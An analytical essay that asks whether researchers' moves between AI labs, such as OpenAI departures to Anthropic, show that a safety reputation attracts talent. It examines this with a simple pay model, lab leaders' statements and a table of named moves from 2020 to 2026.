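# Do safety researchers' moves between AI labs show that a safety reputation attracts talent?

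## The talent motive and what would count as evidence for it

The talent motive is the proposed explanation that AI companies fund safety research partly because a reputation for safety helps them hire and keep researchers, who are scarce and very expensive. Companies have other possible reasons to fund it. Executives may fear the technology, customers want products that behave predictably, and politicians have begun to threaten regulation. The talent motive covers only spending intended to attract or keep researchers. People who think it is strong usually point to researchers who have changed employers, especially those who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024.

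### The labs and the people they compete for

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The main ones here are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX now owns. They hire from each other unusually often. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the careers of about 60 named people, mostly leaders, across some 40 organisations. OpenAI was both the origin and the destination of more moves than any other organisation. A group of senior OpenAI staff started Anthropic after leaving around the end of 2020 because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. By September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

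Only some of those employees do research. Safety researchers work mainly on making AI systems controllable, honest or safe, which includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), evaluation and risk policy. Capability researchers work mainly on making the systems more capable. The two kinds of work overlap. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was the main architect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. The method is a standard alignment technique, and it also helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Any count of "safety researchers" who moved depends on how it classifies people like Schulman.

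The best researchers have a lot of bargaining power because there are few of them. In 2024 the press reported pay packages of up to $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the hiring battles of 2025 pushed packages for the most sought-after people into the hundreds of millions. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Researchers united*, so a person who can make a training run go somewhat better is worth a great deal to the lab paying for it. When such people leave, they often join a direct rival, and their departure may stall a project and unsettle other staff.

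Even a small effect of reputation on hiring could therefore be worth a lot of money. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. A reputation that cut those expenses by 5% would have saved about $158 million in those six months. Evidence is needed on whether any reputation does this, and for which employees.

Researchers have used their position to influence company decisions as well as their pay. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had publicly criticised, and employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company towards accepting regulation. Their power is limited because executives control the budgets and the lab can usually replace someone who resigns in protest, often with someone who has similar views.

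Researchers' bargaining power may also be temporary. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers worry it will weaken as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. *AI safety has 12 months left* goes further, arguing that as productivity shifts from labour to capital, labs will stop appeasing researchers and attend to shareholders instead. If so, even sound evidence from 2024 could be a poor guide to what labs will do later.

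### Four links in the argument

An early press version of the talent motive came from Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. She suggested that a lab's commitment to safety might come to matter in hiring alongside money and access to computer chips. By 2026 an OpenAI investor was telling Curi outright that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to retain top researchers. For this to explain why a lab funds safety research, four things have to be true:

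1. Researchers care about how labs handle the risks of AI.
2. They see a difference between labs in this respect.
3. They choose employers partly because of that difference.
4. The lab notices, and funds safety research for that reason.

Open letters are fairly direct evidence that many researchers care about safety. More than 1,000 people backed a 2026 petition on "pacing the frontier", one of several such letters that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than changing jobs, so the signatures don't show how much any signatory would give up.

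Caring about safety steers people towards a particular lab only if they think the labs differ on safety. A lab's safety reputation is what researchers believe, correctly or not, about how seriously it treats the risks of its AI. Some differences between labs are visible. Fletcher and Khan contrast Anthropic's long-running research on the inner workings of models with xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025, a month before it published any safety documentation. But insiders can disagree about a lab with a good reputation. In 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who had stayed endorsed his concerns. A researcher who cared intensely about safety but concluded that all the labs were reckless would have no safety reason to prefer one over another, and might leave the industry.

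Whether labs respond to what recruits care about is a separate question. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, called talent "one of our most important advantages" and said it needed recruits "who share our mission". This shows that the company considers the beliefs of the people it hires, but not that its safety budget would shrink if recruits stopped caring about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that hiring pressure changes what rivals do, and *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) describes how he tries to apply that pressure.

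A lab can also placate its researchers without funding any research. Brockman's cancelled donation is one example, and OpenAI's late support for a California bill on independent audits may be another. Sources close to the companies gave Curi a competing explanation for the change of tone, saying that executives were adapting to a political backlash and greater scrutiny of safety incidents. To show that recruitment drove a particular safety budget, one would want testimony or documents about how the lab set it.

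Moves between labs are direct evidence only about the third item in the list, the claim that researchers choose employers on safety grounds. Even there, the absence of moves proves little. If every lab matched its rivals' safety spending for fear of losing staff, the talent motive would be driving that spending, yet nobody would have a safety reason to move. There could also be many moves without the talent motive, if dozens of researchers left over safety and executives were content to replace them.

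A researcher who changes labs also has both a reason to leave the old employer (a push) and a reason to choose the new one (a pull), and only one of these may concern safety. For example, someone might quit OpenAI in anger over safety and join Anthropic because a friend works there. That move is stronger evidence that a bad safety reputation drives people away than that a good one attracts them.

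Public statements can help to separate the two, but contracts may distort what people say. Before the practice came to light in 2024, OpenAI had made employees sign strict non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former employees from criticising the company. A former employee's silence about their old employer is therefore hard to interpret.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a researcher has offers from several labs and puts a dollar value on everything each one offers. The researcher picks the lab with the highest total of four terms:

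value of a lab = P + G + S + E

P is annual pay, including any shares at today's price. G is the gain the researcher expects on those shares. S is the value the researcher puts on the lab's safety standing, measured by the pay they would give up for it. It can be zero, or negative for someone who finds caution a nuisance. E is everything else, including colleagues, computing power, and freedom to publish. Axios adds influence over what gets built, the freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach, and status.

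A researcher who chooses lab A over lab B must therefore satisfy this condition:

(S at A − S at B) + (E at A − E at B) ≥ (P at B − P at A) + (G at B − G at A)

The right-hand side is the money the researcher gives up by choosing A. The left-hand side is the combined value of all the non-money differences, and an outsider who knows the right-hand side knows the minimum that value could be. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a worker gives up, or demands, because of a feature of the job other than pay.

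Suppose lab A offers a researcher $1.0 million a year and lab B offers $1.3 million, both entirely in cash, and the researcher takes A. The non-pay features of A must then be worth at least $0.3 million a year more to this person than those of B. They could be worth far more, since the researcher might have accepted $0.7 million from A. The $0.3 million also covers S and E together, so it could come entirely from safety, or from a better computing cluster and a friendlier team.

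Suppose that A's $1.0 million consists of $0.4 million in cash and $0.6 million in shares, and that the researcher expects the shares to triple. The shares would then be worth $1.8 million, which brings A's offer to $2.2 million against B's $1.3 million. The minimum value the researcher must place on A's non-pay features falls from $0.3 million to minus $0.9 million, so this person could dislike working at A and still choose it. The choice is no longer evidence about safety. Even a 50% rise in the shares would add $0.3 million and close the pay gap.

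Rises on that scale are plausible. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its November 2026 listing, and they closed around $105 at the end of that month, a gain of more than 26%. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth over $40 million at the listing price, which is more than 100 years of the $0.3 million annual pay gap in the example. Early employees with very large holdings pull that average up, so a typical recent hire has much less. The windfall also came after many of the moves that people cite, and the model depends on what researchers expected when they decided. Still, expected share gains are a serious confounder, because they could produce the same pattern of moves. Amodei has worried that some newer hires are coming for the money, according to a source who spoke to Axios.

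Cases are most useful when E barely changes. This is why Lazzaro emphasized Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work who left in 2024 for almost the same job at Anthropic. The similarity removes one rival explanation, that he moved for different work, but his pay, shares, colleagues and resources could still have differed.

The model also leaves out the lab's side of the decision. Researchers can choose only among the offers they get, and labs pick people partly for their attitudes. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic gives candidates a culture interview that includes a question about mission and share price. One applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.

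If Anthropic turns away candidates who give the wrong answer about safety, its new staff will look more committed to safety than the applicant pool, even if its reputation drew nobody in. Some of that commitment may also be rehearsed, since candidates are paying thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Anthropic does not negotiate its offers, which makes the pay evidence easier to interpret because a low accepted salary there is unlikely to result from poor bargaining.

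### What the model predicts

If safety standing matters to researchers, safety researchers should move towards labs with a better reputation more often than other staff do. They presumably value S more, so a given difference between labs will lead more of them to move. But S and E are hard to separate for this group, because a lab that takes safety seriously is likely to have a larger safety team and to give it more computing power. An ambitious safety researcher with no moral feelings about the matter would want to work there too. High mobility among safety researchers is therefore consistent with both the talent motive and ordinary career-building.

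Flows should also shift when a lab's standing changes, and reverse if standing was the deciding factor. The usual measure is the flow ratio, which is the number of moves from lab A to lab B divided by the number from B to A. Its level can mislead when the labs differ in size. If A has 4,000 employees, B has 1,000, and 2% of each workforce moves to the other lab in a year, then 80 people go from A to B and 20 go from B to A. The flow ratio is 4, even though employees at both labs are equally likely to switch.

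A change in the ratio soon after a scandal or a broken promise is better evidence, because a reputation can collapse in a week while headcounts usually take months to change. We would still need to check that the lab didn't change its pay or lose its leaders at the same time.

Two other workforce measures need similarly careful interpretation. Two-year retention is the proportion of people hired in a given period who are still at the company two years after joining. Employees who would forfeit shares by leaving early have a reason to stay whatever they think of the lab. The arrivals-to-departures ratio is the number of people hired divided by the number who left over the same period. It will be high at any fast-growing lab, and a lab can grow fast because its products sell.

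A third prediction is that people will accept lower pay to work at a lab with a better safety reputation. Testing this comes closest to measuring S, if the pay comparison includes expected share gains and the jobs are otherwise similar. Real job offers seldom allow such a comparison. Experiments can, by describing two jobs that differ only in the employer's conduct, but their participants are rarely frontier researchers with million-dollar offers.

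Finally, capability researchers should move too. Much of the commercial case depends on this. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on safety research, and its reputation lets it hire anyone who cares about safety for $0.3 million a year less than they would otherwise demand (the numbers are again invented). If only its 50 safety researchers care, the lab saves $15 million a year and needs some other reason to spend the remaining $85 million. If 1,000 capability researchers care as well, it saves a further $300 million a year, and the savings on recruitment alone are about three times the cost of the safety programme.

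If only safety researchers respond to a lab's safety reputation, safety spending mainly recruits people to do safety work. Some of that work improves products, as Schulman's did, but the commercial return is still smaller. A profit-seeking lab would then have much less reason to fund safety for the sake of hiring.

The evidence from prominent careers somewhat supports this narrower picture. Fletcher and Khan found that safety-oriented people tended to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stayed at OpenAI or returned to it. But about 60 mostly senior people are weak evidence about whole workforces, and someone could easily be labelled safety-oriented because they ended up at Anthropic. Lazzaro expected a wider effect. She thought that engineers who build AI systems might also avoid labs they considered reckless, for fear of being blamed for any harm. Settling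 this would require data on ordinary capability staff, whose job changes rarely make the news.

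## What lab leaders say and do about hiring on safety

When people accept an offer from Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Dario Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many came for such a reason. He added that "almost without fail", the other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this. Fore reported the request in December 2026 as an unusual recruiting practice, but Amodei had described it in public about two years earlier.

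The process he has in mind goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic adopts a safety practice that outsiders can see, such as a research team that publishes its work.
2. The practice helps to persuade someone with several offers to choose Anthropic.
3. That person tells the other companies so.
4. Managers at those companies hear the same reason from several more people and get tired of it.
5. They adopt the practice themselves to stop losing recruits.
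6. Anthropic no longer stands out on this point and has to find something new.

The fourth step comes from a talk Amodei gave at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in 2024. He said he tells recruits to write the company they turned down a document listing their reasons, and that after about five of these the company gets "really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. The claim in the 2026 essay is weaker, because a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it.

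Dario Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, recorded in late 2024, he said that one of Anthropic's first teams worked on interpretability, and that the work had no commercial use for three or four years but often drew people to the company. He said he told these recruits to tell the companies they hadn't chosen why they joined Anthropic, and that interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. He didn't say which companies had set up teams because of these messages, or how he knew.

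The request also gives rivals a distorted picture of why they lose people. Suppose 100 people turn down a rival for Anthropic: 20 because of its safety work, 50 because they expect its shares to rise, and 30 because they like the team. Amodei asks only the first 20 to write. If they all do and nobody else does, the rival receives only letters about safety, and its managers could easily conclude that safety explains all of their losses when it explains a fifth of them. Some of the 20 may also exaggerate, because their new boss has told them what he hopes they will say. The rival might then fund safety research to fix a recruitment problem that has more to do with money.

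### The race to the top

The request is part of a strategy that Amodei calls the "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can be both careful and successful, so that others feel pressure to match it. His November essay lists three ways this could work: other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, responsible practices can attract the best people and push competitors to follow, and published analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry.

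Hiring is only one of these routes, and customers may be another. In a recorded conversation that Anthropic released, its co-founders named regulation, workers' preferences and customers' views as forces that could get the rest of the industry to follow. One of them said customers often tell Anthropic they choose Claude because it is safer. A rival that copies an Anthropic safety practice may therefore be trying to win back customers rather than attract staff, and the copying alone would not show which.

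The hiring part of the argument had reached the press by May 2024. Lazzaro wrote within weeks of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI and based her case mainly on his move and other resignations there. OpenAI was facing several scandals at the time, including one over a ChatGPT voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson. Her colleague Jeremy Kahn had reported that OpenAI never gave Leike's team the resources it had promised. These were mostly reasons to leave OpenAI, and a broken promise about resources could drive away any researcher. Lazzaro gave no example of a lab that raised its safety spending in order to hire.

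Amodei doesn't say that recruitment influences which safety projects Anthropic takes on. He told Fridman that the company began its interpretability work to make models safer, and he presented the recruits as a welcome side effect. But he also said that when others copy the work, it "takes away our competitive advantage", and that Anthropic then has to invent something new. This comes fairly close to saying that recruitment does have an influence, though the advantage he meant could include customers and public reputation.

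Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, made a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July. He thinks a responsible company can gain an advantage in recruiting, which pressures its competitors to improve. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial interest in the company's success, so he isn't an independent source.

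In the recorded conversation, however, one of the co-founders said that in their experience people often join Anthropic out of scientific curiosity about AI, and come to share the company's concern about safety later, as they watch the technology advance. If that is typical, a survey of Anthropic's staff would find many people who are committed to safety but didn't join because of it.

Leaders' statements of this kind are weak evidence that a safety reputation attracts people, partly because the statements also serve to recruit. Candidates read Amodei's essays and listen to his interviews, and Anthropic benefits if they believe that the most principled people in the field have already chosen it, whether or not that is true. Amodei also has a partial view, because he hears much more from people who accepted Anthropic's offers than from those who looked at its safety work and went to Google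 anyway.

The same statements are better evidence of what labs believe, which is what matters for explaining their budgets. A chief executive who wrongly thinks that interpretability attracts top researchers may still fund it for that reason. Amodei has said much the same thing since at least 2024 and has built a habit around it, so he probably does believe that safety practices help Anthropic hire. It is harder to tell whether his rivals believe it.

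### How other labs recruit

Meta made its best-known appeal to researchers in the summer of 2025, when it offered some of them pay packages of $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both criticised this approach as destructive to company culture. Amodei said that Meta had hired away far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff wouldn't even talk to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

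Anthropic employees who foresaw part of the company's rise in value could have turned Meta down for purely financial reasons, so their refusals don't prove that they put its mission above money. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion at the time, and by Fore's figures it was worth $1.35 trillion after its listing in November 2026, about 22 times as much, though the gain on each share was smaller because the company issued new shares along the way. Altman's complaint also shows that a lab can appeal to culture against a richer rival without mentioning safety.

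OpenAI, which most accounts of the talent motive describe as the lab that loses talent, has also recruited openly for safety work. In December 2025 it advertised for a "head of preparedness" to anticipate severe harms from its models and prepare defences against them. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that the job paid $555,000 a year plus shares. Altman promoted it himself on X with a fairly direct appeal to mission. He warned that the job would be stressful, and invited applications from people who wanted to help the world defend itself against cyberattacks and gain confidence in systems that can improve themselves.

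On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that he had filled the job by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, where Scandinaro had been on a safety team, according to Tang (2026) in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", and Scandinaro wrote in a post that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

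In this case, a safety researcher left the lab with the stronger safety reputation for its main rival, the reverse of the move people usually cite. One case doesn't refute a general tendency, and the offer included a promotion and possibly a large pay rise, but the move weakens the idea that safety-minded people always prefer the safer lab. Someone who wants to reduce the danger from AI might reasonably think they can do more good at a company with fewer people like them. A poor safety reputation could even be part of the attraction, if the company seemed willing to listen.

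The salary fits the talent motive in one respect, since a lab that researchers distrust should have to pay more to hire them, and $555,000 was high enough to make headlines. But OpenAI is a very rich company, and that much would be unremarkable there for a senior post in other kinds of work. Nobody can say how much of the salary, if any, made up for OpenAI's reputation without knowing the value of the shares or what Anthropic had been paying Scandinaro.

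### Have labs done more on safety after losing people?

If Amodei is right, there should be cases where a lab lost researchers or candidates and then added safety staff, computing power or commitments to stop the losses. Anthropic's co-founders give some examples of rivals copying the company, but no evidence that the rivals did so because they were losing recruits.

The first is interpretability, which Chris Olah leads at Anthropic. Before he co-founded the company, he had worked at Google's AI laboratory and at OpenAI and was already known for interpretability. Rivals therefore knew about the subject before they could have lost anyone to Anthropic over it. Amodei says they took it up for other reasons, some because the research inspired them and some because they didn't want to look irresponsible by comparison.

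The co-founders also point to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a commitment to test models for dangerous abilities at set thresholds and to strengthen safeguards as the models pass them. One co-founder said that the three most prominent AI companies had such policies within a few months. But Anthropic had planned for the idea to spread. Its leaders first discussed it in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, an outside researcher. He then developed it independently because they thought other companies would be less likely to adopt a competitor's idea. The policies could well have spread because Christiano had designed them to suit several companies.

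Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for security risks, is the third example. Rivals copied it "almost immediately", according to one co-founder. That speed doesn't fit Amodei's mechanism well, because a company needs time to lose several candidates, notice that they all give the same reason, agree on a response and hire a team. It seems more likely that rivals thought the team was a good idea and were ready to adopt it.

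CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique of the company, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own claim because it comes from a critic, though it doesn't establish that hiring was the reason. Amodei also made a more modest claim at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that Anthropic had often caused other companies to follow it but "not always", and that it sometimes followed them (transcript from The Singju Post).

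OpenAI in 2024 is a harder test, because it lost many safety researchers in a short time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most intellectual work) and that only about 16 remained by August. This is one former employee's estimate, and he must have relied on others for the departures after his own. OpenAI had also disbanded Leike's team instead of rebuilding it. Its prominent hires in that period were a finance chief, a product chief and a head of strategic initiatives.

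Nothing in that record suggests that the losses led OpenAI to do more on safety. It may not have wanted these people back. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was moving towards products, and a lab doing that could be relieved when its internal critics leave.

Altman said OpenAI was filling the preparedness job because models were improving quickly and starting to present real challenges. OpenAI was also facing several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT, and had warned that its upcoming models might pose a high cybersecurity risk. Any of these would have been reason enough to hire someone, though the job could also be read as a delayed response. OpenAI had moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024, so filling the post again did strengthen its safety leadership. A Bloomberg analyst quoted by Tang added a commercial reason, that Anthropic's attention to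 guardrails had helped it win business customers.

Further losses in 2026 didn't obviously lead to more safety work either. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that a senior safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July, after several other OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic. Weeks later, OpenAI denied a report that it had broken up its preparedness team, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

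The most suggestive sequence of events happened at Anthropic. On 9 September 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a researcher had just quit the company over safety and that a senior colleague had publicly agreed with the criticism. By 12 September, both Amodei and Altman had called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work within the company with access similar to its employees'.

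So a lab did make a significant new commitment within three days of a public resignation, but that is very little time to devise such a plan in response to one departure. The first reason Amodei (2026) gave for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was the speed of AI progress, which he said had increased drastically since about the summer. Altman, who had not lost this researcher, made a similar call at about the same time, which suggests that both men were reacting to something that affected the whole industry. Pressure from employees may still have contributed, especially from those who agreed with the criticism and stayed.

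### Cheap and expensive practices

Even if hiring does push labs to copy each other, it should work much better for some practices than for others. Suppose a rival loses five candidates a year because it has no interpretability team, and that a team would cost $20 million a year. Setting one up pays for itself if each of those five people is worth at least $4 million a year more to the company than whoever it hires instead. At the pay levels of 2025, that is believable for the best researchers. Now suppose the practice is to hold back a new model for four months, at a cost of $2 billion in lost sales. At $4 million each, the company would need to gain 500 such people to break even. (All of these figures are invented.)

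Karnofsky argues that a company can get large safety benefits without giving up much, and that rivals will adopt measures that don't make them less competitive, but he doesn't expect them to follow Anthropic in slowing down. If Anthropic dropped out of the race, he said, other companies would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit people who want to be at the frontier and win. Caution drives those researchers away, so a lab that uses safety to recruit has to weigh the people it gains against the people it loses.

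*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, replying to a critic in October 2026, listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better protection against their use in cyberattacks. He thought the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and he said that rivals sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against the company.

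## Counting the named moves, 2020 to 2026

Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired came because of its responsible practices. Far fewer safety researchers have changed labs prominently enough for anyone to report it. The table below lists 25 moves by 23 people who did safety research or ran safety and risk-policy teams. It leaves out dismissals, such as the three reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), because those people didn't choose to leave. A dash means press reports of the departure gave no next employer, though the person may well have had one.

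| Person | Work before the move | Date | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | OpenAI | Anthropic (co-founder) |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | OpenAI | Anthropic (co-founder) |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability research | Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | OpenAI | Anthropic (co-founder) |
| Jack Clark | Policy lead | Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | OpenAI | Anthropic (co-founder) |
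| Paul Christiano | Led the alignment team | Early 2021 | OpenAI | His own research organisation |
| William Saunders | Superalignment team | By May 2024 | OpenAI | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April 2024 | OpenAI | – |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-led superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence (co-founder) |
| Jan Leike | Co-led superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
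| Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | Safety of future AI systems | By August 2024 | OpenAI | – (all seven) |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, alignment and training methods | August 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Led the "AGI readiness" team | October 2024 | OpenAI | Independent work, planning a non-profit |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research and safety | November 2024 | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab (co-founder) |
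| John Schulman | Alignment research | February 2025 | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Andrea Vallone | Led research on users in distress | January 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Safety team | February 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, earlier led "mission alignment" | July 2026 | OpenAI | – |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July 2026 | OpenAI | – |
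| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | July 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI |

Superalignment was OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Thinking Machines Lab is a start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving her job as OpenAI's technology chief in September 2024.

### Where they went

| Destination | Moves |
|---|---|
| Established rival lab | 5 |
| New company | 7 |
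| Non-profit or independent work | 2 |
| Government | 0 |
| Not reported | 11 |

Of the five moves to an established rival, three were from OpenAI to Anthropic (Leike, Schulman and Vallone). Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Weng returned to OpenAI from her start-up. So there are only three confirmed cases of a safety researcher leaving one frontier lab for another with a better safety reputation.

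Leike is the clearest case of the three. He criticised OpenAI's safety culture as he left and joined Anthropic within weeks (The Decoder, *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*). Schulman joined in August 2024 and left after about five months. Vallone spent three years at OpenAI and founded its model policy team before joining Anthropic's alignment team (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). Leike leads that team, and the two had overlapped at OpenAI, so the chance to work with him could have mattered to her as much as the company's reputation.

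The flow ratio from these moves is 3 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. But nearly half of the destinations are missing, including those of seven researchers who left OpenAI in the months around Leike's exit. Some or all of them may have followed him to Anthropic, and if all seven did, the ratio is 10 to 1. The ratio therefore depends more on the moves with no reported destination than on the known ones. OpenAI was also the larger company, so it had more people who could leave.

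### The founding of Anthropic

The largest group in the table left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan place the founding between December 2020 and February 2021 and name eight people who left OpenAI for it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* puts the number at eleven, including the two Amodeis.

Only four of the eight are in the table. The other four worked mainly on making models more capable or understanding how they become more capable. Tom Brown was lead author on the paper about GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Jared Kaplan originated the research on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Sam McCandlish also worked on scaling, and Ben Mann was on the technical staff.

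The departure of Anthropic's founders is probably the best evidence among the named moves that capability researchers will leave a lab because of how it handles safety. The commercial case for the talent motive depends largely on such people. But Anthropic's safety reputation can't have attracted its founders, because the company didn't exist yet. They also got control of a new lab and a large share of it, which few later recruits could expect.

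OpenAI's alignment team had seven members at the time of the split. About two years later, four were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. Christiano, who had led the team, left to set up his own research organisation. But several people who had supervised the team or worked closely with it did go to Anthropic, so it would be misleading to conclude from the team's members alone that the split had little to do with safety.

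OpenAI also kept hiring people who cared about safety. Kokotajlo joined in 2022, when Anthropic was already about a year old. Vallone spent three years at the company, so she joined around the end of 2022 or later. Heidecke arrived in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Anthropic was small then and may not have offered any of them a job. Still, several of the people who left OpenAI had joined it after its best-known safety dispute, which is easy to overlook in a list of departures.

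### How unusual were the exits of 2024?

A list of people who left means little without the number who could have left. For OpenAI in 2024, the usual figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that of about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), about 16 remained that August. He had already left the company but still had friends there doing this work. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record in reply, but the statement Goldman printed contains no competing figure.

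Kokotajlo's count of leavers fits the public record. Excluding those who left around the founding of Anthropic, twelve people in the table had left OpenAI by the end of that August: Saunders, Kokotajlo, Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and the seven researchers in the shared row. If Kokotajlo counted all of them, public reports name 12 of his 14. His total of 30 is harder to check because it depends on who he thought was working on AGI safety.

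Workforce data published in 2025 put OpenAI's two-year retention at 67%, which allows a rough comparison. Suppose that the same fraction of staff, s, stays from each month to the next. Then:

s^24 = 0.67

s^8 = 0.67^(1/3) ≈ 0.875

About 12.5% of staff would therefore leave in eight months, or 3.75 people in a group of 30. Kokotajlo's figures imply that 14 left, which is 47% of the group and nearly four times the expected number.

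Assuming a steady rate is crude, because two-year retention describes people in their first two years at a company, and some of the 30 had been there longer. But the gap would remain even with fairly large errors. If the group really had 40 members and only 12 left, the expected number of departures would be 5, and 12 is still more than twice that.

The choice of group matters more. Weng had built a separate team called Safety Systems, which had more than 80 people when she left that November, according to 新智元's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report on her career. The team's work included the safety of models that OpenAI was already selling, whereas Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with future systems. If the two groups didn't overlap, adding 80 to his 30 gives 110 safety staff. If the extra 80 people left at the ordinary rate, 10 would have gone in eight months, for a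 total of 24 out of 110, or 22%. That is still high, but less than twice the company's normal rate.

### Fourteen people, but not fourteen separate decisions

If 30 people each had an independent 12.5% chance of leaving, 14 or more would leave about once in 200,000 tries. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because these exits were not independent. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team they had led. Its members all had to decide what to do at about the same time, after the same news, and while some of their closest colleagues were leaving.

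Suppose instead that the 30 people formed six groups of five, and that each group had the same 12.5% chance of leaving together and otherwise stayed together. The chance of at least three groups leaving would then be about 3%, which would be unlucky for OpenAI but not astonishing. The groups are invented, and real teams don't always leave together, but even fairly loose ties between people make a large exit much less surprising.

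Kokotajlo thought the departures weren't coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up". He knew many of them, so his view deserves some weight. But people can decide separately and still react to the same event, and the loss of two leaders and a team within a few weeks was a major one. Something similar happened on a smaller scale later that year. Brundage left in October, OpenAI dissolved his team, and a policy researcher who had worked closely with him soon left too.

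When a team follows its leader to a new lab, the lab's reputation may have persuaded only the leader. Suppose that Leike chose Anthropic because of its safety work, and that five of his former colleagues then joined to keep working with him. A count would show six researchers moving to the lab with the better safety reputation, although only one had moved because of it. The reputation would still have been very valuable to Anthropic, because attracting one influential person led to six people joining. But a lab could perhaps get the same result by offering that person a lot of money.

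The comparison with normal turnover also can't show why the researchers left. They may have distrusted OpenAI's leaders, or they may have left because closing the superalignment team ended the work they had been doing. Rival labs may also have made them good offers while they were unsettled. The numbers would look much the same if OpenAI had closed a robotics team and half its members had found jobs elsewhere.

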